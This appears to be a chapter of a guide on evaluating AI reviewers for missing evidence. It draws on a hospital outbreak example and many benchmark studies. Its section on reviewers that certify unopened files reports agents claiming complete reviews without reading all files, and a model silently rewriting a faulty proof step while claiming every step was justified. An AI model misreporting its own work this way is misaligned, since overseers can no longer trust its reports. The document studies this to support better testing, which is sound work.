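A reviewer that always asks for test numbers will seem to catch their removal from any damaged report. The manager can check for this habit by giving a fresh run the intact report. Suppose the first run caught four of her five deletions, and the fresh run lists nine gaps, including two of those four, even though the intact report contains both facts. Those two don't count as evidence that the reviewer noticed a deletion, so its score drops to two of five, or 40%. The three real gaps she didn't plant should appear on both lists, because the information is missing from both copies.

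Testing on intact copies also measures specificity, the share of complete documents that a reviewer passes. A reviewer that flags all 20 damaged reports and all 20 intact ones has a recall of 100% but a specificity of zero. If tested only on damaged reports, it would look perfect. The clinical-note benchmark described earlier paired each flawed note with a clean version for this reason.

The planted gap needs testing too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran three checks on every defect they planted. A model had to report the defect when given only the relevant files, stop reporting it once the defect was repaired, and not report it when any file needed to identify it was missing. A defect that fails the first check may be too obscure for a fair test, and a model can guess one that fails the third.

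Planted gaps may be easier to find than natural ones, and they include only the kinds of omission the tester thought of. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, altering papers on language processing to introduce a weakness, for example by removing an important comparison. Human reviewers identified 86% of the weaknesses and GPT-4o 52%, or 64% when it could also read related papers. The models date from 2024, so the scores don't describe current ones. The prompt also made the models' task easier by naming the part of the research to examine, such as experimental design.

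### Withholding a source

The manager can remove a whole document from the folder, instead of deleting facts from the report, and see whether the reviewer asks for it. Tallam's Partial Evidence Bench, described earlier, works this way. The test is fair only if removing the document creates a gap. If the head nurse's email quotes the laboratory's result, for example, the analysis doesn't need the laboratory report.

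*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has models investigate simulated cyberattacks by searching computer logs. Of the attacker's actions that the full logs can establish, 63% can be established from more than one set of records. To hide an action, the researchers therefore remove records until no known set is complete. In a control version, they remove the same number of harmless records, so that a drop in performance can't come just from having fewer records. The manager's control would be to remove an unimportant document, such as the car park rota. If the reviewer asks for missing documents equally often in both tests, it has not recognised which document matters.

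If nothing left in the folder mentions the missing report, the reviewer can only say what kind of evidence is missing. It should get credit for answering "a comparison of the strains", even though it can't know that the report exists.

### Comparing with an expert's list

Experts can list gaps that occur naturally in an analysis, but they disagree about which ones belong on the list. In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and a defeater is an objection that undermines it. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which two safety experts reviewed objections written by a model and agreed only weakly on their quality. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls methods based on language models promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgment.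 Neither paper gives the share of experts' objections that a model finds, which a buyer would want to know.

Researchers sometimes exclude cases on which human reviewers disagree. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025), for example, kept only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed. This makes scoring more reliable, but it may remove cases in which one reviewer noticed something the others missed.

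Research on requirements, the statements of what a system must do, provides better numbers. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026), three evaluators agreed on the faults in 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Each requirement had nine possible labels, giving 117 yes-or-no entries, about 30 of them faults. Ten models then reviewed the requirements 100 times each. In a typical run, Claude Opus 4.7 found 33% of the faults and wrongly flagged 11% of the entries without a fault. Only 48% of its flags were right, because entries without a fault were nearly three times as common as faults. GPT-5 found more of the faults, 47%, but wrongly flagged 24% of the entries without one.

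Accuracy scores hid these failures because a model that flagged nothing would have been right on 74% of the judgments, the same as Opus's typical score. Opus missed every unnecessary requirement in all 100 runs, and the share of incomplete requirements it missed ranged from 0% to 100%. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.5 found only 30% of the faults. However, the prompt contained no worked examples, and the study covered faults within individual requirements, not requirements that were missing.

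Other studies come closer to missing requirements:

- The system in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) extracted requirements from informal descriptions and missed 28 of the 71 on a list written by people. In one scenario, it overlooked battery charge and human fatigue. It also added plausible requirements that the text did not contain.
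- In *ReqElicitGym* (2026), models interviewed users to discover unstated wishes. They found some about content and interaction, but nearly all the models uncovered less than 1% of those about visual style.
- *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) had a model infer unstated requirements from interviews at one company. Experts thought 75% could save time. This figure resembles precision, and there was no list of the requirements the model failed to infer.

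A model may list a real gap that the expert missed. Xu and colleagues found that of all the limitations listed by either a model or the human reviewers, only 14–16% were listed by both. This could mean that the models did poorly, that the reviewers' lists were incomplete, or both. Someone has to check the model's extra items, as the manager did.

In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) checked whether reported gaps were genuine, but did not try to estimate recall because nobody has a complete list of the situations that a technical standard fails to cover. They had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 search standards for 5G mobile networks without a prescribed method. Of the 530 gaps these models reported, 244 were genuine, and 185 were choices that the standards leave open on purpose. The researchers' own tool, SpecLens, limits the search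 to narrower questions about when a step applies, what it changes, what order steps come in, and whether a step must eventually happen. Using SpecLens, the weaker GPT-5.4 mini reported 197 gaps, of which 185 were confirmed either by a check of existing software or by two experts who agreed. The two sets of findings were checked differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a precise definition of a gap can matter more than a stronger model.

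A completeness table can also reflect how the analysis was built. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) uses STPA, a hazard analysis method in which analysts list the actions each part of a system can take and work out how each could become unsafe. Its table shows a safety rule for all 156 unsafe actions because a program created a slot for every action and then a rule for every slot. The full score can't reveal parts of the system that nobody listed. When models from five companies ran the standard method, their thoroughness varied more than threefold.

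### Waiting for later events

Events can reveal gaps that neither the tester nor an expert thought of. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time on a hazard analysis for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents." This judgment was made in hindsight about an analysis done by people, and the paper doesn't count the incidents that the analysis would have missed.

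The hospital could also test a reviewer on closed investigations like those suggested earlier for training, using outbreaks the model can't have read about.

Recorded events are a biased sample of what can go wrong. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) compares model-suggested hazards with voluntary aviation reports, which favour events that people noticed and survived. A suggested hazard may be real even if it has not happened yet. A good warning can also prevent the event that would have confirmed it, and a test against recorded events would then count the warning as a false alarm.

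### Reviewers that certify files they have not read

All four tests can show that a reviewer missed something, but not whether it checked the material. In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues reported how often agents claim to have checked files they never opened. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as checking a payments service before release, each with 100 to 519 files. Each task fit in the models' context windows. The researchers counted a file as seen if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output.

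Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unseen in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw part of every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unseen and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| Left files unseen and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unseen and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |

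Agents therefore gave a misleading account in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Unlike those in MExAS, the search study described earlier, the prompts included a question about how the agent had scoped its review. The agents that admitted leaving files unseen missed the most defects, but they did warn their readers.

The researchers wrote the tasks to demand thorough reading and refined them using Claude Opus, so the rates may not apply to ordinary work. Newer models have come out since. In a separate experiment on six of the models, requiring the agent to use helpers raised the share of planted defects it reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews became rarer, but 93.8% of them were misleading, up from 80.7% without helpers. The manager should therefore check the reviewer's list of opened documents against its log.

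Agents also miss defects in files they have read. When all the evidence for a defect had appeared in an agent's context, the agent reported the defect 83.2% of the time. To study some of the failures, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a mathematical proof with one faulty step. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and then had no error to report. It also claimed that every step had a justification, though the faulty one had none. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text. An agent could also notice a defect but lose track of it while writing the final report.

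A reviewer on the ward could make the same mistake by reading "clean every bathroom daily" in the cleaning schedule as evidence that somebody cleaned them. The prompt at the start of this section therefore includes a request for exact quotations, though nobody has tested whether they help.

### Where evidence gets lost

When an analysis lacks a fact, the remedy depends on whether the evidence was unavailable, the agent failed to obtain it, or the agent obtained it but did not cite it. APTInvestBench separates these cases by counting

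- N, the facts that a complete account would establish
- R, those that the available records can establish
- O, those that the records returned by the agent's searches can establish
- K, those that the records cited in its report can establish.

Suppose ten facts would explain the ward's infections. The folder can establish six, the agent opens documents that establish four, and its report cites enough to support three. Then

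K/N = R/N × O/R × K/O = 0.6 × 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.3

Of the seven facts, four require new documents, two require a better search, and one requires only a better report. A reviewer that treats all seven as "missing evidence" would send the manager to the laboratory for information already in the folder.

Wang and colleagues tested 11 models on ten attacks, with up to seven versions of the logs for each. On average, the models obtained sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the logs could establish, but cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0%, so readers could not verify much of what the models found. These counts do not measure whether a model understood the records, and a report may describe an action correctly while citing too little to prove it.

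Two versions of an analysis can have similar total coverage but miss different facts, so the manager should compare them fact by fact. When the researchers removed the network logs and kept those from individual computers, citation coverage fell by only 1.6 points on actions that could be established with either set of evidence. Yet 35.5% of the actions supported in the original reports lost their support, while other actions gained it. In 72.7% of the losses, the agent had not obtained enough evidence the second time. In the rest, it had obtained the evidence but did not cite it.

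### Telling an agent what it missed

In June 2026, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, tested whether research agents improve their reports when told of their gaps. The agents searched the web and wrote cited reports on 50 tasks, which a model scored against criteria written by experts. Each agent then revised its first report, either after reviewing it alone or after feedback on weaknesses in its research. The feedback might advise using quarterly company filings instead of annual totals, but it did not supply the missing facts. These are the average scores out of 100:

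| Version of the report | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 37.8 | 44.8 | 57.2 |
| Revised after self-review | 40.2 | 44.9 | 56.7 |
| Revised after feedback | 53.1 | 56.2 | 65.4 |
| Revised again after more feedback | 54.5 | 51.2 | 69.4 |

Self-review led to more searching but hardly any improvement, because the agents lost about as much as they gained. One round of feedback helped all three agents, which then met 35–40% of the criteria they had previously failed. The model that wrote the feedback knew which criteria each report had failed, so an ordinary reviewer would probably help less. The two GPT models are also old.

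The next revision lowered GPT-4.1's score because the agent rewrote the whole report each time. It kept 27% of its citations and lost 24% of the criteria it had already met, while DeepSeek kept 54% of its citations and lost 9% of those criteria. The manager can instead ask for changes only to the passages that a gap affects, then repeat the earlier presence checks on the new version.

Feedback can't help an agent find evidence that is out of its reach. In a financial task, the agent was told to use quarterly filings but declared one quarter's cash flow unavailable. Every calculation that depended on it failed, the rewrite dropped some correct figures, and the score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

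### Choosing which gaps to close

Checking each gap on a list takes time. If the manager needs 15 minutes to check each of the reviewer's 12 gaps, she spends three hours and finds seven real ones, which is about 26 minutes per real gap. At a precision of 20%, she would spend 75 minutes per real gap.

Help from a model can also make people worse at finding problems. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026), 34 students inspected software requirements with and without ChatGPT. They identified problems less accurately with ChatGPT and saved no time. The students were beginners using older models, and the problems were mostly unclear wording and contradictions, so the result may not hold for experts checking a list of gaps.

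To shorten the list, the manager can start by removing gaps that would not change her plan. SpecLens filters the gaps in a standard in a similar way. For each gap, a model describes two to four readings that the text allows, and an ordinary program compares the results. The program ranks a gap highest if one reading accepts a message that another rejects, and drops it if every reading leads to the same outcome. On the ward, the manager can ask whether she would act differently depending on whether testing had changed, and keep the gap on the list if she would.

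She can then rank the remaining gaps by the value of closing each one:

value = chance that the answer changes the plan × average gain if it does − cost of getting the answer

CruxBench scores a question by how far its answer moves a probability, but a large move is worth little if she would act the same way regardless. Suppose the extra cleaning would take 240 hours of staff time, and changing the plan would gain 160 hours on average after allowing for the risk that the change is a mistake. With invented figures for the rest, the ranking might be:

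| Gap | Chance of changing the plan | Cost of the answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did testing change in March? | 50% | 1 hour | 79 hours |
| Did the patients carry the same strain? | 30% | 1 hour | 47 hours |
| Did cleaners complete the planned rounds? | 20% | 6 hours | 26 hours |
| What did patients complain about in February? | 0% | 2 hours | −2 hours |
| Is any shared equipment contaminated? | 10% | 40 hours | −24 hours |

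She should recalculate after each answer. If the laboratory confirms that more testing explains the rise, the cleaning records matter much less.

Staff time is also the wrong measure for some gaps. Contaminated equipment could kill a patient, and counting that harm might move the equipment question from the bottom of the list to the top. A person should make that judgment, because models are poor at rating risk. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on hazards from real car-safety projects, all involving a vehicle that accelerates or drives unexpectedly. With examples in the prompt, the models nearly always identified who was in danger, but their best F1 score for the official risk category, averaged over the categories, was 0.26. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made one dangerous error more common. The models rated 41.0% of the hazards that needed special safety measures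 as needing none, up from 14.9%.
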